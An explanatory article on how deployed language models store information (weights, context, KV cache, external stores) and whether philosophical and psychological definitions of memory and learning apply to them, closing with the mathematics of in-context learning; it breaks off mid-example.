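# Memory, learning and agency in deployed large language models

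## How a deployed language model runs and where it keeps information

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text likely to follow it. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that determine how it turns input into output. The developer then normally freezes the weights and uses the model to answer requests, a stage called inference. During inference the model is stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one request, or call, to the next, so each output depends only on the weights, the input and some random sampling.

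Products such as ChatGPT and Claude do not look stateless, because they refer back to what a user wrote an hour ago, and some bring up facts from earlier conversations. Engineers, psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether any of this counts as memory or learning. They also disagree about whether such a system can be an agent, roughly something that represents its surroundings, has goals and acts on them, and about whether several models working together could form a single agent. Much of the disagreement depends on where information is stored in the system and what puts it there.

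### A chat of two messages

*Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who build products on its Claude models, illustrates this with a very short conversation. A user writes "Hello, Claude", gets the reply "Hello!", and then asks for a description of large language models.

When the first message arrives, the product assembles a prompt. The prompt contains the user's message, markers that show who is writing and, in most products, a system prompt (standing instructions from the product's maker). A program called a tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. The first request in Anthropic's example is 12 tokens long.

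The model's layers use its weights to transform and combine the tokens, producing a probability for every token in the vocabulary. For example, "Hello" might get 0.7 and "Hi" 0.2, with the remaining 0.1 spread over tens of thousands of other tokens. Sampling software then picks one token according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At zero, it always picks the most likely token. The software adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the longer text through the same weights, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply.

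The user then asks the second question. The model has kept nothing of the first exchange, so the product sends the first message, the reply and the new question together, 30 tokens in total. From these the model produces an answer of 309 tokens. Anthropic tells programmers to "always send the full conversational history", and OpenAI calls each text-generation request "independent and stateless". According to Anthropic's guide, the earlier replies in the history need not have come from Claude. A programmer can write an invented reply into the transcript and the model will continue from it, because it has no record of its own to check against.

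Mathematically, the model is a function. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) writes it as f(p) → a, where p is the prompt and a the answer. Anything from the first call that should affect the second has to go into a new prompt, p′. Since sampling is random, a stricter version has the function return probabilities. *LiveMem* (2026), a paper on long-running models, writes this version, in slightly simplified notation, as y ~ p(y | C, θ), where the next token y is drawn from a probability distribution that depends only on the context C and the weights θ. Once text has dropped out of C, it can affect the output again only if an outside system fetches it back.

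C has a maximum size, called the context window, which limits how much text the model can take into account in one call. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the prompt and the reply both count toward this limit. Windows have become large. In 2026, Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* announced general access to a window of a million tokens, enough for several long novels.

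The model sometimes receives less than the whole transcript. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, but only some of Anthropic's models keep that reasoning in the context on later turns. When a conversation reaches a set length, Anthropic's interface can replace the older part with a summary, and later replies then draw only on the summary of that part.

The product does not always store the transcript itself. Anthropic has a trial feature that stores the conversation on its own servers, so that the programmer sends only the new message. The stored copy expires five minutes after the last request. OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* describes a similar option, in which a request can name the previous response. These features change where the transcript is stored, but the model still receives it as input on every call. A discussion on OpenAI's developer forum,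 *Responses API*, quotes the company's documentation as stating that customers still pay for all the earlier tokens in the chain as input on every call.

### What the key-value cache saves

A store called the key-value cache avoids most of the work of running the whole text through the model again for every new token. At each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which depend on that token and the text before it. For the newest token it also computes a query. The layer compares the query with the keys of the text so far, turns the matches into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. This operation, called attention, is how earlier text influences later text. Later tokens never change an earlier token's key and value, so the server can compute them once and keep them.

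The server could therefore recompute everything in the cache from the text and the weights. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, tested this on six small open models of up to 4 billion weights. They generated 30 tokens from each model with the cache, then again without it, reprocessing the entire text for every token. Both methods produced the same 30 tokens on all six models, but generating without the cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

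The cache saves time but takes up memory. Gemma 3 4B, the largest of those models, has 34 layers, each of which stores 4 keys and 4 values of 256 numbers for every token. At 2 bytes a number, that comes to 136 kilobytes per token. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) describes a case in which the cache for a context of 128,000 tokens fills 41.9 gigabytes, and compares the time needed to move such a cache between machines with the time needed to recompute it. Engineers can choose between the two because the cache is disposable.

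Some providers keep the cache for a while between calls. *Stateful Inference for Low-Latency Multi-Agent Tool Calling* (2026) argues for this with the example of a five-turn conversation, with 150 tokens per turn and a system prompt of 200 tokens. The last prompt is about 950 tokens long, and only 150 are new. Over all five calls the server receives 3,250 tokens, of which 2,300 are repeats. The paper calls a server that keeps its cache "stateful", which is a fair description of the server, but the output still depends only on the text. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) proposes a model design with a more elaborate saved state and says the same rule applies to it. A server that has saved only the text can rebuild the state by replaying it, and a change to an earlier token invalidates everything cached after it.

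In practice, using the cache can change the output because computers round their numbers, and rounding makes the result of a long addition depend on the order of the terms. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, ran three older open models on 700 school mathematics problems, with and without the cache, at the 16-bit precision common in deployment. They repeated the comparison under different settings, for a total of 31,500 pairs of runs, and the two texts differed somewhere in every pair. In a smaller test at 32-bit precision, no tokens changed. It is unclear how large the effect usually is. The smaller test found a flip rate of only about 1 percent at 16 bits, and Qasim and colleagues, who used a different 16-bit format and much shorter outputs, saw no differences. But the 32-bit result shows that the cache holds no extra information, since extra information would affect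 the output at any precision. In *AnchorKV* (2026), a small model gave bit-for-bit identical outputs from its original cache and a rebuilt one on 1,765 examples when the computing conditions were matched.

Rounding can also cause a model to give two different answers to the same question at temperature zero. The first request leaves nothing behind that could influence the second, though users may take the difference for hidden memory. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes most of this variation to server load. A server processes requests from many users in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Because of rounding, a different order can produce a slightly different sum, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen.

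### Weights, context and external store

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) classifies what people call a model's memory by where the information is stored. Parametric memory is in the weights. Contextual memory is whatever the current prompt contains. External memory consists of logs, user profiles, documents and databases that the product keeps outside the model. The product copies selected text from these sources into the prompt. The distinctions matter most when someone wants to know how a piece of information was added and how to remove it.

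| Store | What writes to it | How long it lasts | Who can erase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training | Until someone trains the model further or retires it | The developer, by more training or by replacing the model; with openly published weights, anyone, but only in their own copy |
| Context | The product, from user messages, model replies and retrieved text | One call, unless the product sends it again | The product's operator; often the user, by starting a new conversation |
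| External store | The product's software, its users, or the model through a tool | As long as the operator's policy allows | The operator; the user, where the product offers a control |

Pretraining is the first and largest of several kinds of training. Software runs the model over an enormous body of text, checks how much probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights to raise that probability. This minimises the average of −log p(actual next token), called the cross-entropy. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For instance, developers use pairs of instructions and good responses to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that responds to requests.

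In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more probable. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come from human preferences. For mathematics and programming, van Duijn and colleagues explain, a simple program can score answers by checking whether they are correct. All these procedures change the same weights. Fine-tuning rewrites numbers that also hold the model's knowledge and skills, so Lin criticises the common belief that it adds a removable filter to a neutral core. Facts are hard to erase from the weights partly because each is spread over numbers that serve many other purposes, rather than stored at a known location as in a database.

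The external store affects a reply only after the product copies something from it into the context, but the effect can then be large. Lin cites a test of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, on FreshQA, a set of questions that call for up-to-date facts. Adding search results to the prompts raised the model's accuracy by 32.6 to 49.0 percent with no change to its weights.

Information can also move from one store to another, which makes it harder to erase. Deleting a saved profile does not remove text the product has already copied from it into a running conversation or that conversation's log. If the developer later trains on the logs, some trace of that text may end up in the weights.

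### Model, instance, thread and product

A name like "Claude" can refer to several things, and a claim true of one may be false of another. The model is the weights together with the rules for computing with them, stored as files that a developer can copy. An instance is one copy of the model running on particular machines. Providers run many instances at once, each serving many people.

A thread is one conversation or task, continued from call to call through its transcript. The two calls in the two-message chat could run on machines on different continents, and the thread would still continue because the second machine receives the same transcript and has the same weights. Two threads running on one instance at the same time share only the weights, unless the product passes text between them. Programmers also use the word more narrowly. In Anthropic's *Threads*, a page on its service for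 long-running tasks, a session has one primary thread and may have child threads, so a single job can involve several transcripts.

The product is everything around the model: the system prompt, the filters, the external store, the tools and the code that assembles each prompt. For systems that act through tools, van Duijn and colleagues call this code the harness. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) describes a coding assistant whose software rebuilds the context from scratch on every call, including the descriptions of all its tools and the results of past actions that are no longer needed.

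Separating the model from the product helps explain the behavior of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with openly published weights. It refuses or gives official answers to some politically sensitive questions. Lin reports that part of this censorship is in the weights and part comes from filters on the servers behind DeepSeek's own app. A downloaded copy runs without those filters but still has the censorship in its weights. Outside groups have since reduced that censorship by further fine-tuning or by editing the weights directly.

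### Two slogans

A conversation does not change a deployed model's weights, so one user's correction does not improve the answers the next user gets. The model can still seem to learn from chats, usually for one of two reasons. Within a conversation, it may do a task better because the context now contains examples or corrections, which researchers call in-context learning. Across conversations, the product may have saved a note and copied it into a later prompt. Chats can also influence the next version of the model if the developer uses the logs to train it.

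The claim that a language model "remembers nothing" is accurate for the bare model between calls but misleading about almost everything else. The weights retain a great deal from training, occasionally word for word. The context contains the conversation for as long as the product keeps sending it. The operator may also store logs and profiles outside the model for months, whether or not that text ever enters a prompt again, and Lin locates many of the privacy risks in this storage. A user who relies on the claim when typing in something confidential is mistaken about the product, even though the model itself will keep no trace of it.

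## Whether the definitions of memory and learning fit a deployed model

Psychologists, philosophers and engineers define memory differently, and a deployed language model can meet one definition while failing another. Suppose, for example, that a user named Maria tells an assistant that her sister is getting married on 14 June. The date could appear in a reply in five ways.

1. Maria asks in the same message how many weeks away the wedding is, and the reply uses the date.
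2. Twenty messages later, she asks when to book a flight. The product has sent the transcript again, and the model finds the date there.
3. The product saves a note of the date. A month later Maria starts a new thread, and the product copies the note into the prompt.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on old transcripts, including Maria's. The model can then give the date with nothing about it in the context.
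5. The developer trains a successor model from scratch on data that include the transcript, and the successor can give the date.

The last two cases are unlikely for one private remark among billions of sentences, but using the same fact in every case makes the definitions easier to compare.

### Kinds of memory in psychology

Most psychologists use a classification that goes back to Endel Tulving, who separated episodic from semantic memory in 1972. Episodic memory is memory of events in one's own past, such as giving a talk in Budapest. Semantic memory is general knowledge, such as the fact that Budapest is the capital of Hungary. Tulving also recognised procedural memory, which covers skills such as riding a bicycle. Working memory, a term from a separate line of research, is the ability to briefly hold a few items in mind and use them.

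Whether a memory is episodic or semantic depends partly on how the person acquired it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Memory* (2017) gives the example of someone who went up the CN Tower as a child but knows this only because his parents told him later. His knowledge of the visit is semantic, even though the visit is part of his own past.

Tulving at first required an episodic memory to include information about what happened, where and when. He later put more weight on the experience of remembering, in which a person seems to relive the event. Many researchers who study animals have kept the earlier criterion because they cannot observe what an animal feels, and some use the term "episodic-like" memory to avoid claiming that animals have this experience.

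A test can show whether a language model reports what was said and when, but no accepted test shows whether it relives anything. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026) deny that language models have "lived episodic memory", meaning memory of personally experienced events with their sensory and emotional context.

### Two theories of remembering

Philosophers have mostly asked what it takes to remember an event. The best-known answer is the causal theory, which C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher published in 1966. As Michaelian and Robins explain in *Beyond the causal theory?*, a person remembers an event under this theory only if three conditions hold:

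- The person now represents the event.
- The person experienced it when it happened.
- The experience caused the present representation by way of a memory trace, an internal state that the experience left behind.

Michaelian and Robins use the story of Roger to show why the third condition is needed. Roger goes to a magic show and later loses all memory of his past in an accident. In one version, he invents stories about his past, and one happens to match the show in every detail. He is not remembering, because the show did not cause the story. In another version, Roger told his friend Lane about the show before the accident, and Lane now describes it to him. This time the show did cause Roger's belief, through Lane, but he has relearned the event, not remembered it. Under the theory, a person can remember with the help of a reminder, even a long one, as long as a trace inside the person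 also helps cause the memory.

Kourken Michaelian's simulation theory requires neither the trace nor the causal link. It draws on evidence that people rebuild their memories from several sources, often with errors, and that remembering and imagining use closely related processes. Andonovski and Michaelian, in *Naturalism and Simulationism in the Philosophy of Memory*, give two conditions for remembering an episode. The person must now have a representation of the episode, and it must come from a properly functioning "episodic construction system" that aims to represent an episode from the person's own past. "Properly functioning" means that the system tends to represent such episodes accurately. Someone who has lost every trace of a birthday party could therefore still remember it if this system builds an accurate picture of the party from other information.

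### Definitions from engineering

Engineers usually want a definition they can apply to a system without deciding what it experiences. In *Memory in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) define memory as a persistent state that is written during training or inference, that the system can later address, and that then systematically affects its output. This covers the weights, the context and any outside documents that reach the prompt. The definition doesn't require experience or a link to the past, so a dictionary file would count as memory if a product copied its entries into prompts.

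Some engineers define memory more strictly. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, point out that a system can have a long context window or a good search tool and still lack reliable long-term memory. They think memory also involves deciding what to store, when to update it, how to settle conflicts between entries and what to delete. A product that only resends the transcript does none of these things.

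Definitions of learning differ similarly. In machine learning, the word often means training, which adjusts a model's weights. Psychologists and philosophers more often define learning in terms of behavior. The Stanford entry describes a broad sense of memory as the outcome of learning, which can include any change that experience makes in an agent's behavioral tendencies. Requiring the change to last gives a usable behavioral definition of learning. Theoretical computer scientists also define learning formally, in terms of how reliably a procedure generalises from examples.

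Both informal definitions need some revision. The weight definition has to mention experience, because developers sometimes round off a model's weights to save space, which changes the weights without teaching the model anything. Even then, it rules out by definition any learning that happens outside the weights. The behavioral definition doesn't specify how long a change must last or whose behavior has to change.

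### The five cases

The two philosophical theories concern events, so for them the table shows whether the system remembers Maria telling it the date. The "nearest type" column gives the psychological category that fits best by function and does not imply that the mechanism is the same.

| Case | Nearest type | Causal theory | Simulation theory | Addressable state | Learning as weight change | Learning as lasting change in behavior |
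|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same call | Working | No | No | Yes, briefly | No | No |
| Earlier in the thread | Working or episodic-like | Model: no. Thread: disputed | Unclear | Yes | No | Model: no. Thread: yes |
| Saved note | Semantic | Model: no. Product: disputed | Unclear | Yes | No | Model: no. Product: yes |
| Fine-tuning on transcripts | Semantic | Disputed, probably no | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
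| Retrained successor | Semantic | No | Original version: no | Yes, in the successor | Successor: yes. Old model: no | Product: yes. Old model: no |

Whether several of the definitions are met depends on whether the subject is taken to be the model or the conversation thread. Twenty messages into the chat, nothing about Maria has stayed in the model. But the thread includes the transcript, which contains the date because Maria's message put it there. If the thread is what remembers, the transcript can count as an internal trace. The thread would then also need to have experienced the conversation and to be the same subject throughout, and this second claim raises the philosophical problem of personal identity.

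The causal history of fine-tuning counts against calling it real memory, even though it looks like the best candidate because the date ends up inside the model. Sven Bernecker, a later defender of the causal theory, requires an unbroken chain of traces from the experience to the recollection, but only a log on a disk carried the date between the conversation and the fine-tuning. If Lane repeated the story of the magic show until Roger could never forget it, Roger would have a lasting internal state, but it would come from Lane's telling, and he would know of the show only as a fact. The fine-tuned model is in the same position with Maria's message. The verdict could be different for a model whose weights changed while it processed the message.

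A weaker objection to the fine-tuned model is that the causal theory requires each trace to be distinct, while each fact is scattered across the weights. Bernecker accepts that a trace can be physically spread out, provided its content is passed on, and traces in the brain may well be spread out too.

The simulation theory is harder to apply because its second condition concerns how the mind works. A model asked what Maria said earlier produces a representation of a past episode, often an accurate one. It is unclear whether this representation comes from a specialised process for reconstructing the model's own past, or whether the model is simply answering questions about text. Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, notes that models of this type contain no dedicated memory subsystem, so he defines their memory by what they can do. Training could still have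 produced a specialised process without anyone designing a separate part for it.

### Events known only from text

The successor model fails the causal theory for a simpler reason: it did not exist when Maria sent her message. Philosophers call the relevant principle the previous awareness condition. In *(In defence of) preservationism and the previous awareness condition*, Openshaw quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who held that a person can remember the transit of Venus in 1769 only if he perceived it at the time. A model trained on astronomers' reports can know a lot about the transit, but by Reid's standard it does not remember the transit. Nearly all the historical knowledge in a model's weights is of this kind.

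Whether a model can remember a conversation is less obvious. Maria's message only reports the wedding, but it is also part of the conversation, and the model processed it when it arrived. The model was therefore present at the conversation in a way it will never be at the wedding. Whether this satisfies the previous awareness condition depends on what awareness is, and Openshaw leaves open whether awareness has to be conscious. If it does, a model can remember a conversation only if it is conscious, and a theory of memory cannot settle whether it is.

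Michaelian now rejects the condition altogether. Openshaw quotes him as finding "no deep difference" between remembering his own arrival in Grenoble in 2015 and imagining Napoleon's arrival there in 1815, and as counting both as episodic remembering. On this later version of the simulation theory, a model's absence from an event would no longer disqualify it from remembering the event, though it would still need the right kind of construction system.

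Openshaw thinks the theories conflict less than they seem to, because they explain different things. The simulation theory describes the kind of process involved in remembering, the causal theory explains which event a memory refers to, and epistemic theories explain when remembering succeeds. This division is useful for understanding a common chatbot failure, in which a user asks about an earlier chat that is not in the context and the model gives a detailed, plausible account of it. The process may be much the same as when the transcript is in the context, but nothing links the account to the earlier chat. If some of the details happen to be right, the model is like Roger with his invented story.

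### Whether a saved note is memory or testimony

A model that reads the saved note is in the same position as Roger when Lane tells him about the show. It has no internal state from the original conversation and knows about that conversation only from the note. By the causal theory's standard, the model relearns the date every time it reads the note, so the note works as testimony, or information accepted on someone else's word. This holds even if the model wrote the note itself through a tool, just as a person who reads a diary entry about a day he has completely forgotten is relearning what happened.

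The main argument on the other side comes from *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). It describes Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, so he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga wants to see it too, and recalls the address unaided. She believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed this before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as Inga's stored belief guides hers. If only this role matters, part of Otto's memory is in the notebook.

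"The Extended Mind" lists four features that make it convincing to treat Otto's notebook as part of his memory. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, he accepts it automatically, and he endorsed it when he wrote it down. The paper leaves open whether the fourth is necessary. A short profile that a product copies into every prompt has the first two features, and it has the third to the extent that the model relies on it without question. The fourth is doubtful, since the product's software may have written the profile without the model's involvement.

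Other kinds of store have a weaker claim to be memory. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later reply to critics, Clark says that mobile access to Google does not count, because people do not accept search results as automatically as they accept their own memories. He gives other people's opinions as an example of information that we normally examine before accepting. So even under the theory most generous to external memory, a model that searches the web, or a large collection of documents by many authors, is consulting sources rather than remembering.

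A common objection to the argument is that Otto at first believes only that the address is in the notebook, and forms a belief about the address itself when he reads it. Clark answers that nobody describes Inga as first believing that the address is in her memory, and that Otto uses his notebook just as unthinkingly. The objection has more force against a language model. Inga and Otto both exist and have plans between lookups, but no part of the model runs between calls, so there is less reason to credit it with a standing belief.

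Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that written words have meaning only by convention, while brain states have meaning of their own. Clark doubts this distinction and points out that people can think with conventional symbols, for example by imagining a Venn diagram. Even if the objection holds in Otto's case, it doesn't distinguish a model's notes from the rest of its context. Maria's live message and the saved note both reach the model as tokens, so conventional meaning can't disqualify only one of them.

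Adams and Aizawa also argue that biological memory follows regular patterns that notebooks lack, such as people's tendency to recall the first and last items of a list best. Janik found the same pattern in GPT-J, an early open model with about 6 billion weights. He gave it lists of up to 20 facts, such as "Paul has a guitar", followed by unrelated text and then a question. The model did best on facts near the beginning and end of the list. Adding more facts about the same people harmed its recall more than adding a similar length of filler. Janik argues that the model picked up these patterns mainly from the way people write. If so, a system can show typical features of human memory without sharing the mechanism behind them.

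Michaelian (2012) gives the most thorough criticism in *Is external memory memory?* He accepts that minds may extend into the world but denies that notebooks are memory. He finds that human memory lacks three of Clark and Chalmers's four features, because people store things they never endorsed, cannot reach much of what they have stored, and check what they recall before accepting it. He also argues that a notebook's function is to preserve information, while human memory reworks information at every stage and preserves some of it. He concludes that the two are different kinds of thing, as fool's gold and gold are. Loader (2013), in *Is my memory an extended notebook?*, similarly objects that the Otto story treats Inga's memory as a kind of notebook from the start.

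The external stores in some AI products are closer to human memory than paper is. Han and colleagues describe systems that summarise old entries, merge duplicates and let unused ones fade. They warn against reading too much into the resemblance, because the designers chose these operations as policies and did not reproduce what happens in a brain. Michaelian's argument therefore still applies, although "preservation" no longer describes everything an external store does.

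Even if the notebook argument succeeds, it does not show that the model remembers. Otto has one notebook, but a deployed model may read Maria's notes in one call and a stranger's in the next. The standing belief about 14 June could belong only to the product as it works for Maria, which includes her notes. The note is therefore arguably part of the product's memory, but the model receives it as testimony.

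Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe false information that someone had slipped into his notebook, but leave the question open. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running AI systems, reports that typical logs keep the text of past events without its source, its time or any indication of how far to trust it. A model that reads such a log cannot tell its own record from an entry that someone else planted. Otto accepts what his notebook says automatically, which helps to make it part of his mind. In a model, automatic acceptance is a security weakness, so designers have good reason to make models treat notes as testimony.

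### The comparison with amnesia

People often compare language models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who keep their older memories but cannot form lasting new ones. *Memento and Large Language Models* (Barak, 2023) compares them to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who relies on notes, photographs and tattoos. Barak asked ChatGPT for a poem about the 2022 World Cup final, which took place after the model's training data ended, and it wrote vaguely about an unnamed winner. Given a summary of the Wikipedia article, which served as one of Leonard's notes would, it wrote about Argentina, France and the players who scored. At that time a prompt and its reply together had to be under 2,000 words, so the comparison fit better than it does for a model with a context window of a million tokens.

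Clark had used the same film to defend the notebook argument. Another character tells Leonard that he knows nothing because he will forget their conversation within ten minutes. Clark thinks that Leonard does come to know new things through his notes and tattoos. Barak adds a point from computer science: splitting a computation into steps that each use only a limited context and some notes does not restrict what it can ultimately compute. A system with this kind of amnesia can therefore solve very hard problems, but this does not settle whether it remembers anything.

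The comparison with amnesia fits the model's fixed store of old knowledge and its dependence on notes, but it fits much less well in other respects. Henry Molaison, the best-known patient with this condition, improved with practice at a drawing task he did not remember doing, so his procedural memory still worked. A model with frozen weights does not improve even in that way from one thread to the next, unless the product gives it notes. Molaison also remembered his childhood, whereas the model's knowledge from before the cutoff comes mostly from other people's writing. And an amnesic patient lives one continuous life, usually with the last few minutes still in mind, while a model can be running in thousands of unconnected threads at once.

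A store of information can be memory even if nothing new can be added to it. A patient with amnesia who can form no new memories can still remember the capital of France. *Cognitive Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that a language model has no true memory, partly because human memory keeps changing with experience and the model's weights do not. By that standard, what the patient still knows would not count as memory either.

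### Mapping Tulving's types onto a language model

Several papers assign Tulving's types of memory to parts of a language model. In *Memory, Consciousness and Large Language Model*, Li and Li (2024) treat knowledge in the weights as semantic memory and the input context as episodic memory. They argue that the weights cannot store events in sequence, while the context keeps its tokens in order. They suggest that trained habits, such as starting a new line after each paragraph, correspond to procedural memory. They also expect longer context windows to remove the need for an external database.

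The semantic part of this mapping works well. Facts in the weights are general, last a long time and usually carry no record of their source. The episodic part is weaker, as Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *Episodic Memory is the Missing Piece for Long-Term LLM Agents*. They list five properties of episodic memory and check which of them other kinds of human memory and current methods for language models have. The table combines some of their judgements.

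| | Long-term | Available for explicit reasoning | Formed from one exposure | Specific to one event | Linked to when, where and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human episodic memory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human working memory | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model: methods that extend the context | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human semantic memory | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Model: efficient fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
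| Model: retrieved documents | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |

In Pink and colleagues' comparison, the context has the same properties as working memory, and fine-tuning has the same properties as semantic memory. No method has all five properties. An external store that recorded the time, source and circumstances of each event would come closest to episodic memory in function. Pink and colleagues propose building such a store and gradually training its contents into the weights.

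Engineers do not always separate the types of memory that psychologists distinguish. Zhang and colleagues use a single category, "procedural/episodic" memory, for records of events and intermediate steps that a system uses across sessions. Psychologists distinguish the two sharply because people can describe an episode they remember but often cannot put a skill into words. A log of how a task went is closer to an episode, and becomes something like a skill only when the system turns it into a reusable procedure. Han and colleagues use Tulving's terms but attach a warning to each type. The warning for episodic memory is that retrieved episodes are engineered records, not human recollections.

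*Memory GAPS* (Chauvet, 2024) tested whether definitions of memory fit a language model by adapting one of Tulving's experiments for a small open model with 7 billion weights. The model received a list of 48 words and was then asked whether particular words had been on it. With the list and the question in the same prompt, it made no mistakes. With the list in the first message of a chat and the questions in later ones, it answered yes for 46 percent of the listed words and for between 41 and 50 percent of the unlisted ones, so it could hardly tell them apart. Tulving's human subjects, after a delay, answered yes for 71 percent of the listed words and at most 20 percent of the others. Chauvet suggests that associations from training overwhelmed the list. The result is a poor guide to current models, which are far larger and handle long conversations much better, but it shows that text in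 a transcript is not automatically available to a model as a memory.

Newer work makes a more limited claim. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) examines how models with long context windows judge which of two past events came first. It reports that recovering the context in which an event occurred is central to these judgments, as some theories propose for human memory. The cautious term "episodic-like" comes from research on animals. It suits the evidence, which covers the order of events but not whether the model relives them.

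### Questions left to experiment

Some of the conclusions follow from the definitions and from how a deployed model runs, so no experiment could overturn them. If remembering requires an internal trace of the original event, a model with frozen weights cannot remember anything from an earlier call, however well it uses its notes. If learning means a change in the weights, no learning happens in ordinary use. Someone who says an assistant has learned a user's preferences can accept both points and still be right about the product as a whole.

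Other disputes depend on facts about particular models. When examples in a prompt help a model do a task, the model may be acquiring something new or only using an ability it already had. Li and Li favor the second explanation, and cite an experiment in which models seemed to rely on their training rather than on the task the examples defined. A definition also can't predict whether fine-tuning on Maria's transcript would let the model use the date in an unrelated conversation, or how much other knowledge the fine-tuning would damage. Experiments are also needed to determine whether a model has a specialized process for reconstructing its own past, as the simulation theory requires.

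These questions are easier to study in a language model than in a person. Salehjahromi and colleagues point out that researchers can separately change the weights, the context, the external store or the model's internal activity, then repeat the same test.

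## Mathematical and experimental work on learning from the prompt

### Few-shot prompting in GPT-3

Until 2020, developers who wanted a language model to do a particular task well usually fine-tuned it on thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead wrote some solved examples into the prompt of OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. They then added an unsolved example and let the model continue the text. For translation, the prompt might contain several English sentences, each followed by its French version, and then one more English sentence.

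Researchers call a prompt zero-shot if it has only an instruction, one-shot if it has one example, and few-shot if it has several. GPT-3's context window held 2,048 tokens, typically enough for 10 to 100 examples. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the model answered 64.3 percent correctly with no examples, 68.0 percent with one and 71.2 percent with several. The few-shot score was as good as any from a fine-tuned model that also had to answer without looking anything up. Larger models gained more from the examples than smaller ones.

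The TriviaQA examples did not contain the answers to the new questions, so they presumably helped by showing what kind of answer to give. Brown and colleagues called the effect in-context learning. In a footnote, they explained that they meant the name to be neutral about whether the model learns a new task from the examples or only recognises one from its training.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

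In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie, Liang and colleagues developed the idea that the model recognises the task. Most documents follow a pattern. An encyclopedia biography, for example, tends to give a person's name, then nationality, then occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer this hidden pattern, which Xie and colleagues call a concept. If a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the most likely concept is one that links names to nationalities, and GPT-3 continues with "Polish".

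They write the model's prediction as an average over all possible concepts:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

Each concept's prediction is weighted by how probable that concept is given the prompt, so the examples select among concepts the model already has. Suppose only two concepts are possible, nationality and occupation, and occupation starts out favored 99 to 1. If each example is ten times more probable under nationality, the odds are about even after two examples and about 100 to 1 for nationality after four.

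Xie and colleagues prove that the prediction error approaches its minimum as the number of examples grows. The proof assumes that the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, simple random processes that move between unobserved states and emit a token at each step. It also assumes that the language model has fitted this text perfectly and that the text includes the concept behind the prompt. Finally, each example must provide enough evidence for this concept to outweigh the oddness of the prompt, which jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" in a way that real biographies do not. Human language is not a mixture of such processes, and no real model fits its training text perfectly. Because the proof assumes that training already covered the concept, it cannot show whether a model could learn a truly new task.

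Xie and colleagues tested the theory on a small artificial dataset, and the results supported it. They generated text from hidden concepts and trained two kinds of network on it, transformers (the design behind current language models) and LSTMs, an older type. Both learned from examples in the prompt, and accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. The ability did not emerge when the training text lacked the concept structure.

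Evidence from real language models is less favorable to the Bayesian account. When the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian predictor's forecasts should have the martingale property, which means they don't drift in a predictable direction. If the predictor now gives "yes" a probability of 60 percent and then sees one more example drawn from its own predictions, its new forecast must still average 60 percent. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models in statistics, cites experiments in which language models violated this property, so Bayesian inference can describe them only approximately.

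### Gradient descent inside the forward pass

Developers train a model by gradient descent. They calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the error, then adjust all the weights slightly to reduce it. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a simplified attention layer can produce the same prediction as one step of this procedure during a forward pass (a single run of the input through the layers), without any change to its own weights.

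A small case shows why. The prompt contains two examples, in which 1 goes with 2 and 2 goes with 4, and then asks what goes with 3. The rule is to double the number, so the right answer is 6. Gradient descent can fit a predictor y = wx to the examples, starting from w = 0. The usual measure of error for N examples is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

and one step with learning rate η changes w by

Δw = −(η/N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

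With N = 2 and η = 0.2, the change is 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1. The predictor is now y = x, so its prediction for x = 3 rises from 0 to 3, halfway to the correct value of 6.

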